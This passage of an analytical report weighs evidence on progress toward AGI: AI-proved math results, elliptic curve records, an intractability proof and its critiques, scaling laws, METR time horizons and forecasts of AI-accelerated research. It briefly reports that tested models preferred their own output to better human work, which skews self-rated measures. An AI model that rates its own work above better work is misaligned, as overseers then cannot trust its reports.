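A few spectacular results could be a biased sample, since companies choose what to attempt and what to announce. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) took a broader view, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them and counting how many had been resolved and when. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before the analysis appeared in early December. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

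The analysis also tests the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which might need only a fast search. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and his colleagues found a similar share in OpenAI's October release, classifying 78 of its 372 results, or 21%, as counterexamples.

These figures show that machines can do more than find counterexamples. They are weaker evidence about abstraction, because someone can assemble a long proof entirely from known methods, and a counterexample may depend on a new way of seeing the problem.

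Ranking by mentions favours old problems with well-known names, and a problem can be popular because it is easy to state rather than because the answer would be important. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls counting solutions from existing lists a crude measure, and says that the value of AI's contributions to mathematics is hard to quantify. A more basic difficulty is that the count doesn't show whether a machine has formed new concepts. Every problem on such a list is stated in concepts that people already had, and although a machine might invent a concept on the way to an answer, the solution would be counted the same way without one.

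OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and Leech and colleagues report that the company claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 it released. That is about 234 problems, or about 6% of those the model tried. This rate is remarkably high for research problems, at an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, but the other 94% may include most of the problems that need new ideas.

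The Riemann hypothesis is some evidence against that reading. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that one could reasonably have suspected AI of solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the sign to watch for, rather than choosing it after the fact. According to Yudkowsky, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035 a week before the proof.

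### Elliptic curves and the technique of 2006

The search for elliptic curves of high rank went differently. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and number theorists want to know which solutions are fractions. One such solution is x = 3, y = 5. The line that touches the curve at that point meets it again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another. Repeating constructions of this kind produces every fractional solution from the first one, so the curve has rank 1. A curve that needs two independent starting points has rank 2, and so on. Nobody knows whether the rank can be arbitrarily high.

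| Date | Highest known rank (at least) | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 28 | Noam Elkies |
| 2024 | 29 | Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
| August 2026 | 30, then 31 | Alpöge and Ava Howell, with Claude |
| October 2026 | 32 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude took days to beat a record that had taken mathematicians years. theHigherGeometer (2026) posted the equation of the rank-32 curve on Mastodon on 17 October.

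Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on AI and mathematics, argued in November that this race shows AI's current limits. Li estimates that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ curves, of which three have a rank of at least 32. All the new records depend on slicing a suitable surface in the right way to get promising curves, a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006. Li has found several more surfaces that work, but they play the same role as the original. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, thinks that settling whether ranks have a limit would take "some kind of genuine new idea". New records did not come every week, as Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes had half expected they would. That pace would have suggested that someone had a secret method for reaching any rank.

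This is a good example of search without a new concept, but it doesn't show that AI can't form one. Mathematicians haven't found the missing idea either, and more searching helps find record curves. One could have said much the same about the Riemann hypothesis a month before it was proved.

### Research without a proof checker

Results in mathematics may overstate the models' ability, because a proof assistant flags their errors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested them on work without such a check. In October it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standards they expect of people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6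 Astra, averaged 65%.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

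The sample is small, and one organisation's idea of good work isn't a general measure of originality. But these weaknesses are more relevant to concept formation than an unsolved equation is, because forming a concept usually means discarding several worse ones without anyone marking them wrong. A model searching for a proof gets a clear signal when an attempt fails, but when it plans a research project it has to judge the idea itself, and the tests suggest that its judgment is the weaker part. The leading score still rose 17 points in less than a month, so this weakness may not last.

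### Whether the proofs contain new concepts

Mathematicians disagree about how original the AI proofs are, partly because they have had little time to read them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is among the more impressed. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he refers to the "clever new ideas" in all 372 of the October papers and expects people to do all sorts of new things with those ideas once they understand them.

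The more specific assessments describe new uses of old ideas. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, a field that studies long-run averages. He found this trick, and two papers that use it, in the model's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that he thinks could hardly be farther apart. The October paper on the Riemann hypothesis proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but Leech and colleagues note that it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the November proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

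A model that recognises that an old technique applies to a problem nobody had connected with it is abstracting in this report's sense, because it has to ignore nearly everything that makes the two problems look different. This is strong evidence against the sceptic's premise that fitting probabilities to data yields only surface regularities. It also goes well beyond what Lake and Baroni's small networks could do with "zup" and "wif". But the model is extending an existing category to new members rather than creating a new category as Galois did.

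Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians also have to decide which conjectures are good. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes geometer Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, "Not theorems, by themselves." On this view, machines have so far automated proving theorems, the part of the job that is easiest to count. To address a similar gap, the ARC Prize Foundation plans to test invention in ARC-AGI-4.

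A new concept should leave evidence that others can check. It would appear as a definition that was in neither the prompt nor the earlier literature, and it would be useful for problems other than the one it was made for. One rough measure is length. If a definition takes d pages to set out and saves s pages in each of k proofs, it pays for itself when

k × s > d.

A 10-page definition that saves 3 pages in each of 20 proofs saves 50 pages overall. A definition that helps with only one proof may be just a convenient abbreviation. Length doesn't capture everything people value in a concept, such as the new questions it leads to, but it can be measured in Lean files. Researchers could list the definitions in the Riemann proof that have no counterpart in the literature, then check which ones later proofs use.

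It would also help to know where the ideas came from. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October proofs, along with compressed summaries of the model's attempts. Without fuller records, outsiders can't easily tell whether a model came up with an idea itself or got it from someone who had already partly worked it out.

As of early December 2026, no definition from an AI proof has clearly passed a test like this. How much that matters depends on what AGI means. Very few people ever form a concept as useful as the group, so a machine would need to do so to match the best mathematicians, but not to match a typical adult. It is also very early to judge. Galois's main paper appeared only in 1846, fourteen years after his death, and mathematicians took decades more to see how much else his groups described.

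## A claimed proof that learning from data cannot produce human-level intelligence

Experiments can show what particular machines can't do, but later machines often succeed. A proof that learning from data can't produce human-level intelligence would apply to later machines too, and van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They call producing such intelligence this way "intrinsically computationally intractable" and conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind.

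ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible* quotes the lead author, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, as calling AGI with human-level cognition "impossible". The paper itself makes a weaker claim. It grants that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist, but argues that nobody could find such a program by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

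### Intractable problems

Computer scientists judge a problem's difficulty by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, n. They call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning at most about nᶜ steps for some fixed c. If n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A computer doing a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years to finish the second method.

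For some problems, finding a solution may be slow but checking one is fast. *Computational Complexity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of a jigsaw with no helpful pattern. Assembling it could take a very long search, but anyone can see at a glance whether a finished one is right. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP.

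Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Nobody has proved this belief, which is written P ≠ NP. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* explains that a proof is difficult because it would have to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including strange ones that don't resemble a search.

### The learning problem

Van Rooij and her colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also assume that a suitable program exists.

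The task, which the researchers call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a limit K, such that

P(A's behaviour in s is one that people might show) ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours and |Bₛ| is the number that people might show in situation s, so a random guess is right with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. The margin ε(n) only has to be non-negligible, which means at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large. Suppose people might show 64 of 1,024 possible behaviours, n is 100 and the margin is 1/n². Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time, and the program would need to be right at least 6.26% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's chance of success on each attempt also only has to be non-negligible.

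The researchers chose these generous conditions to strengthen their argument. If even this version of the task is intractable, they reason, the real one must be harder, since actual training data are full of errors and gaps.

### The reduction

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives samples, each made up of a string x and a single bit y. It is promised that one of two cases holds and has to decide which. Either some efficient program of length at most k always predicts y from x, or no program of that length, however slow, is right more than a tiny amount above half the time.

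Encryption gives some intuition for why this is hard. A good cipher can produce bits that look like coin flips to anyone without the secret key, even though a short program containing the key can predict every bit.

Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each string x as a situation and each bit y as the behaviour, and set K equal to k.
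2. Run the learning method many times on samples.
3. Test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the best.
4. If the best program clearly beats 50%, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does better than chance.

If a perfect program exists, the learning method will probably find a useful one given enough runs. With a 1% chance of success per run, for example, 500 runs give a 99.3% chance of at least one success. If no program can beat chance, the tests will almost certainly show that. So a fast solution to AI-by-Learning would give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. But van Rooij and colleagues say that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, which they infer from a result Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. They therefore conclude that AI-by-Learning is also intractable, and call this the Ingenia theorem.

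### The assumption about NP

Hirahara's proof uses randomised reductions, which use coin flips to translate one problem into another. The Ingenia theorem is therefore conditional on NP ⊄ BPP, a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It means that no polynomial-time method can solve every problem in NP, even if the method may flip coins and occasionally make a mistake. Most computer scientists believe this too, so the assumption is reasonable.

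In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the proof assistant Lean checked the proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, with conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The hypothesis was that solving it takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero, where n is the number of variables.

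The refutation doesn't affect the Ingenia theorem, which requires only that NP-hard problems take more than polynomial time, not that they take exponential time. P versus NP remains open. But the refutation does weaken the step from the theorem to a forecast. Van Rooij and colleagues take intractability to mean that the required resources become astronomical for anything but trivially simple situations. A quantity can outgrow every polynomial without becoming astronomical that soon. 2^√n eventually exceeds any fixed power of n, but at n = 100 it is only 1,024. NP-hardness alone doesn't establish that a problem is hopeless at the sizes people care about.

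The length limit K is a further restriction. Hirahara describes the setting of the 2022 result as lying between proper learning, in which the answer must have a prescribed form, and improper learning, in which the learner may return any efficient program. AI development is much closer to improper learning, since developers would accept a program a thousand times longer than the shortest one that works. Stronger assumptions about encryption would give a similar theorem without the length limit, but they wouldn't address the most serious objection, which is about the data.

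### Which data the proof covers

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, points out that the claimed proof uses one symbol, 𝒟, for two different things. In the problem statement, 𝒟 is the distribution of human behaviour, meaning which situations people meet and what they do in them. In the reduction, 𝒟 is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, which might be the output of a cipher. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail completely on the cipher, and then the reduction wouldn't work.

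The paper's appendix closes this gap by requiring the learning method to succeed "regardless of the distribution". This makes the reduction valid, but it turns AI-by-Learning into the problem of learning any function at all from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are not learnable in this sense. According to Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), van Rooij and colleagues actually proved that, under standard assumptions, some functions whose examples a computer can generate efficiently are unlearnable. Requiring efficient generation excludes some bizarre cases but not ciphers.

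Human behaviour is much more structured than that. Guerzhoy's examples are photographs, which have regular patterns at several scales, and chess moves, which follow the rules of chess. A learner can rule out most conceivable distributions before it sees any data.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out tasks that machines can learn. One could replace "AGI" with "recognising the objects in ImageNet" throughout, without changing the mathematics, and conclude that nobody can train an image classifier, but AlexNet did well on that task in 2012. The substitution also works for sorting pictures into light and dark by their average brightness, which a simple program can learn from a handful of examples by finding a cut-off.

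A defender could answer that these tasks are narrow, whereas human intelligence has to deal with an unlimited range of situations, a difference that van Rooij and colleagues emphasise. But the reduction does not depend on this difference, since its "situations" are arbitrary strings and its only "behaviours" are 0 and 1.

### Hard in general, easy in a special case

Logic puzzles illustrate the mistake. 3-SAT is NP-hard, but 2-SAT, in which each condition mentions at most two variables, is easy. "A or B" means that if A is false, B must be true. So a computer can guess a value for one variable and fill in the values that this forces. If it reaches a contradiction, it tries the other value, and if that fails too, the puzzle has no solution. If it finds no contradiction, it can keep those values and move on. With three variables in a condition, ruling out one still leaves a choice between two,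 and these choices multiply as the computer works through the puzzle.

An NP-hardness proof therefore concerns the worst cases of a general problem. If the assumption about NP is right, the proof shows that no fast method handles every case, but it doesn't show which special cases are easy. The blog post *The Girl Who Proved P = NP* quotes a textbook passage presenting such a proof as a reason to start looking for efficient algorithms for special cases.

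Van Rooij's own field does something similar. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020), which van Rooij co-wrote, notes that choosing a rational action is intractable in some cases. People still choose actions all day. When a theory implies that people solve an intractable problem, the 2024 paper recommends that psychologists try to revise the theory until the problem is tractable. The same advice seems right for AI-by-Learning. If the problem is intractable as stated, it may not be the one AI developers have to solve.

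Human behaviour might still be a hard special case, but showing that would need a separate proof based on a mathematical description of human behaviour, and nobody has such a description.

Showing that most distributions are hard to learn would not be enough either. Whether problems are hard on average is a separate and largely open question. Hirahara and Nanashima, in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, link this question to learning by proving that NP is hard on average exactly when the length of the shortest program that fits some data is hard to estimate on average. But even a proof of average-case hardness would concern randomly generated problems, and human behaviour isn't a random choice from all the things a computer could do.

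### Possible repairs

One answer can be drawn from the 2024 paper. People can in principle carry out any computation with pen and paper, and van Rooij and colleagues regard this as a basic property of human cognition. If so, human behaviour includes the results of arbitrarily complicated algorithms, and the hard cases may already be in the data.

Guerzhoy considers this repair and doubts that it works. People have little working memory, so they write down intermediate steps when they follow a long procedure. If the training data include those steps, learning may become much easier. If the data leave them out, the task may become hard for uninteresting reasons. For example, a machine learning system can't learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message, unless the key is in the data. People can't do this either, so a system's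 failure doesn't show that it lacks human-level intelligence. People may also follow mostly known algorithms rather than arbitrary ones, and code for many of these is already available as training data.

The researchers also argue that intelligence cannot be built piece by piece. If developers could tractably model each mental ability and tractably combine the models, they could tractably model the whole, which the theorem rules out. The logic is valid, but it adds no independent support because it depends on the theorem applying to human behaviour.

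Van Rooij and colleagues' remaining defence is the empirical claim that existing AI systems deviate substantially from people, and that anyone who finds a system very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. Earlier comparisons in this report did find differences, such as the properties that language models associate with abstract words. But the theorem's threshold is just above chance, and they say that existing systems fail to meet it, which is hard to believe of language models. If a person could plausibly continue a sentence with 1,000 of 50,000 words, guessing would produce a plausible word 2% of the time. Any model that writes fluent English produces one nearly every time.

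The theorem concerns growth as situations become more complex, so it neither rules out success nor predicts failure at any particular size, including the size of the situations that people face.

### The evidence from evolution

In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution, a physical process that has produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable for any physical process, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt P ≠ NP than accept that such an event happened.

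This is a good reason to doubt that human-level intelligence is out of reach for every blind search. It is a weaker answer to van Rooij and colleagues, whose theorem is about learning from samples of human behaviour. Evolution didn't work that way, and it had billions of years and a whole planet. It also solved a problem of only one size, which tells us little about how the computation needed grows with the size of the problem. The argument does show that anyone who claims the problem is intractable needs to explain how people came to exist.

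### No free lunch

The part of the theorem that still holds is a stronger version of an older result, the no-free-lunch theorems. As Guerzhoy summarises them, these imply that no learning method is better than another on an arbitrary problem. Suppose an animal has three features, each present or absent, and a hidden rule labels it safe or dangerous. There are 8 possible animals and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. After a learner has seen the labels of 6 animals, 4 rules still fit, one for each way of labelling the other two. Whatever the learner guesses for each of those two animals, the guess is right under two of the four rules. If all rules are equally likely, no method does better on those two animals than flipping a coin.

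Results like Hirahara's show that, if the assumption about NP holds, learning can be hard even when a short, efficient program can compute the rule. The no-free-lunch result does not establish this, because most of the rules it covers are patternless. Under the NP assumption, no fast method can always find a comparably short program that beats chance, even when a short program is guaranteed to fit the data perfectly.

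So a learner always needs an inductive bias that suits its data. Guerzhoy notes that convolutional networks are thought to be easy to train on photographs because their design fits the structure of natural images. *The subset parity learning problem* describes a task that the usual bias fits badly. The learner must work out a hidden rule, under which the label depends on whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. With 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible choices of which bits count. A neural network learns by small adjustments, and in this task each adjustment carries almost no information about which bits matter. The post compares this to searching with a device that answers "warmer" or "colder" but almost always at random. Yet if the labels contain no errors, a method based on school algebra can usually find the rule from little more than 100 examples, because each example gives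 an equation about which bits belong to the rule.

Whether statistical learning can reach human-level intelligence therefore depends on how well its biases suit the world people live in, and on whether developers can improve them where they don't. Training can supply some of these biases, as the networks with learned priors showed. Complexity theory can't answer the question without a description of the particular learning methods and the actual world.

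Anyone who says that machine learning will *inevitably* produce AGI needs a guarantee that the search will succeed, and nobody has one. Van Rooij and colleagues are right about this, and their critics, including Guerzhoy, accept it. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is achievable. But someone who says only that AGI is likely doesn't need a guarantee, just as engineers routinely use methods that nobody has proved must work. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone builds a system with human-level language, they will do it before anyone proves that such a system is possible.

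## Forecasts built on trends in scale and performance

People who expect AGI soon are extrapolating from a long record of progress, though they have no proof that learning from data will produce AGI. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known summary of that record in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

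His explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. During a typical research project, the amount of computation available hardly changes, so building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, computers become far more powerful, and programs designed around human knowledge often can't make good use of the extra power. In chess, for example, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs modelled on how masters think.

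The ARC puzzles followed the same pattern, as solvers built on language models far outscored the hand-written grid operations that won in 2020. Convolutional networks are a partial exception, because their design suits images. Sutton's lesson also gives no date for general intelligence, and he has since criticised language models in particular. To estimate a date, forecasters need something that changes at a measurable rate.

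### Scaling laws

One candidate is the loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a language model's loss to its size and its amount of training data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and arrived at

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens of training text. Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The other two terms are the penalties for a model that is too small and for too little text.

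The researchers' model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times as many weights and ten times as much text, the loss would be 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. This would take about 100 times as much computation, which is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token would rise from about 14% to 16%, and the formula limits it to about 18% at any scale.

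The constants are uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data in 2024 and put E at about 1.82. With their constants, the same tenfold increases would lower the loss from about 1.97 to 1.89. In both versions the loss falls smoothly, but each further reduction of the same size takes more resources than the last. This supports the optimist's premise that more data and computing power keep improving prediction.

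We can't tell what a model can do just from knowing that its loss is 1.81. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a model learns to give those answers a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.01. Its average loss falls by only about 0.0005. A model can therefore gain a major new ability with almost no change in its loss, and a larger drop might come from many small improvements in spelling and style.

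The formula also covers only the first stage of training. Since 2024, developers have made large gains by using reinforcement learning and letting models reason at length before answering, and N and D don't measure either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

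Part of this gain may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of spending on computation. Within a fixed budget, a company can raise reinforcement learning's share from 1% to 50%, a fiftyfold increase, but after that it can at most double the share.

### METR's time horizon

Most recent forecasts start from a measure of performance instead of the loss. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced one such measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

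METR pays people with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives each model the same tasks and fits a curve of roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)ᵏ],

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 50% of 8-hour tasks, 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

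The time horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the model works on it, since models usually finish several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem.

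The table's figures through Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the last figure from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
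| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | – |

The intervals widen because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. By May 2026 it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore used a new set with much longer tasks, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

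### From a doubling time to a date

METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the 228 tasks, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for the November update. That is still about tenfold growth a year, so the expected slowdown had not clearly begun.

If the doubling time stays constant, the wait for a longer horizon is

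months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon).

A common milestone is a work-month, or 167 hours. Reaching it from 8 hours takes log₂(167/8), or about 4.4, doublings. The table shows how many months this would take from 8 hours and from a 40-hour work week.

| Doubling time | From 8 hours | From 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 31 | 14 |
| 4 months | 18 | 8 |
| 3.6 months | 16 | 7 |

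The doubling time matters more than the starting point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. A plausible systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but at 3.6 months per doubling, that shifts a forecast date by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. It could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

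A more basic objection is that equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has steps that all represent the same amount, as degrees Celsius do. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that, for AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth therefore required little improvement in capability. This is less of a problem for the recent trend, because above 30 minutes the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumes, and the horizon has kept doubling quickly there.

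The bigger uncertainty is whether the trend will continue. METR fits an exponential curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, but growth that eventually levels off can look exponential at first. The doubling time could also shrink. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months. This is conceivable because someone who can manage a year-long project may need no further skill to manage a ten-year one.

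A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows how hard this is to judge. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 was halfway to that figure, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached about 40 hours, her 80th-percentile forecast.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

If AI helps researchers build better AI, the next improvements should come sooner than they would on a steady trend. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic that year investigating whether this was happening. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

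Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's analysis of Anthropic's scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which implies that AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

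Both numbers are uncertain. The 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. If 1.4 is right and the 80% still applies, AI's contribution is only about 1.3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing didn't explain the acceleration, but that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

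In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which is a weakness because Epoch AI's tests found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. But this bias would probably have affected both months, so it can't easily explain the whole increase.

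The forecast date depends heavily on whether the acceleration compounds. Suppose AI progress now runs at twice its old pace. If the pace stays there, progress that would have taken five years at the old pace takes 30 months. If each year's worth of progress raises the pace by a further 20%, it takes about 22 months. If each year's worth doubles the pace, the five years' worth take 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 months, or less than a year in total. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses this kind of reasoning to claim that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

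### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. The group bases its forecasts partly on a computer model that tracks "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The model estimates how much effective compute AI needs to automate coding, then simulates how automated coding and research would speed up later progress.

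The group originally used METR's time horizon to forecast when AI would reach the first milestone, being so useful for coding that a company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give it up. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that this method has huge weaknesses. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI. They subtract 1 from the uplift, estimate how quickly the result doubles, and extrapolate. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast now, one doubling would make them 2 times as fast, and the next 3 times.

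METR's report on Anthropic conflicted with the model's forecasts. As recently as August, even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives new forecasts for two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, defined as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. The second is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

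These are the dates that their methods gave for the first milestone:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's model, keeping only simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extrapolating AI's skill at choosing research directions in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the uplift to software research per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
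| Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | late 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Extrapolating staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |

The update reports that all its authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give the second milestone a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. That milestone is more demanding than most definitions of AGI, since few people are better than top experts at anything.

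The methods agree more closely than the evidence justifies, because several rely on data or staff reports from one company, and METR's report was the largest influence on the forecast. The group's record also suggests that its forecasts could be either too fast or too slow. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure later revised to about 75%. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, AI was then speeding up research by only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the forecast.

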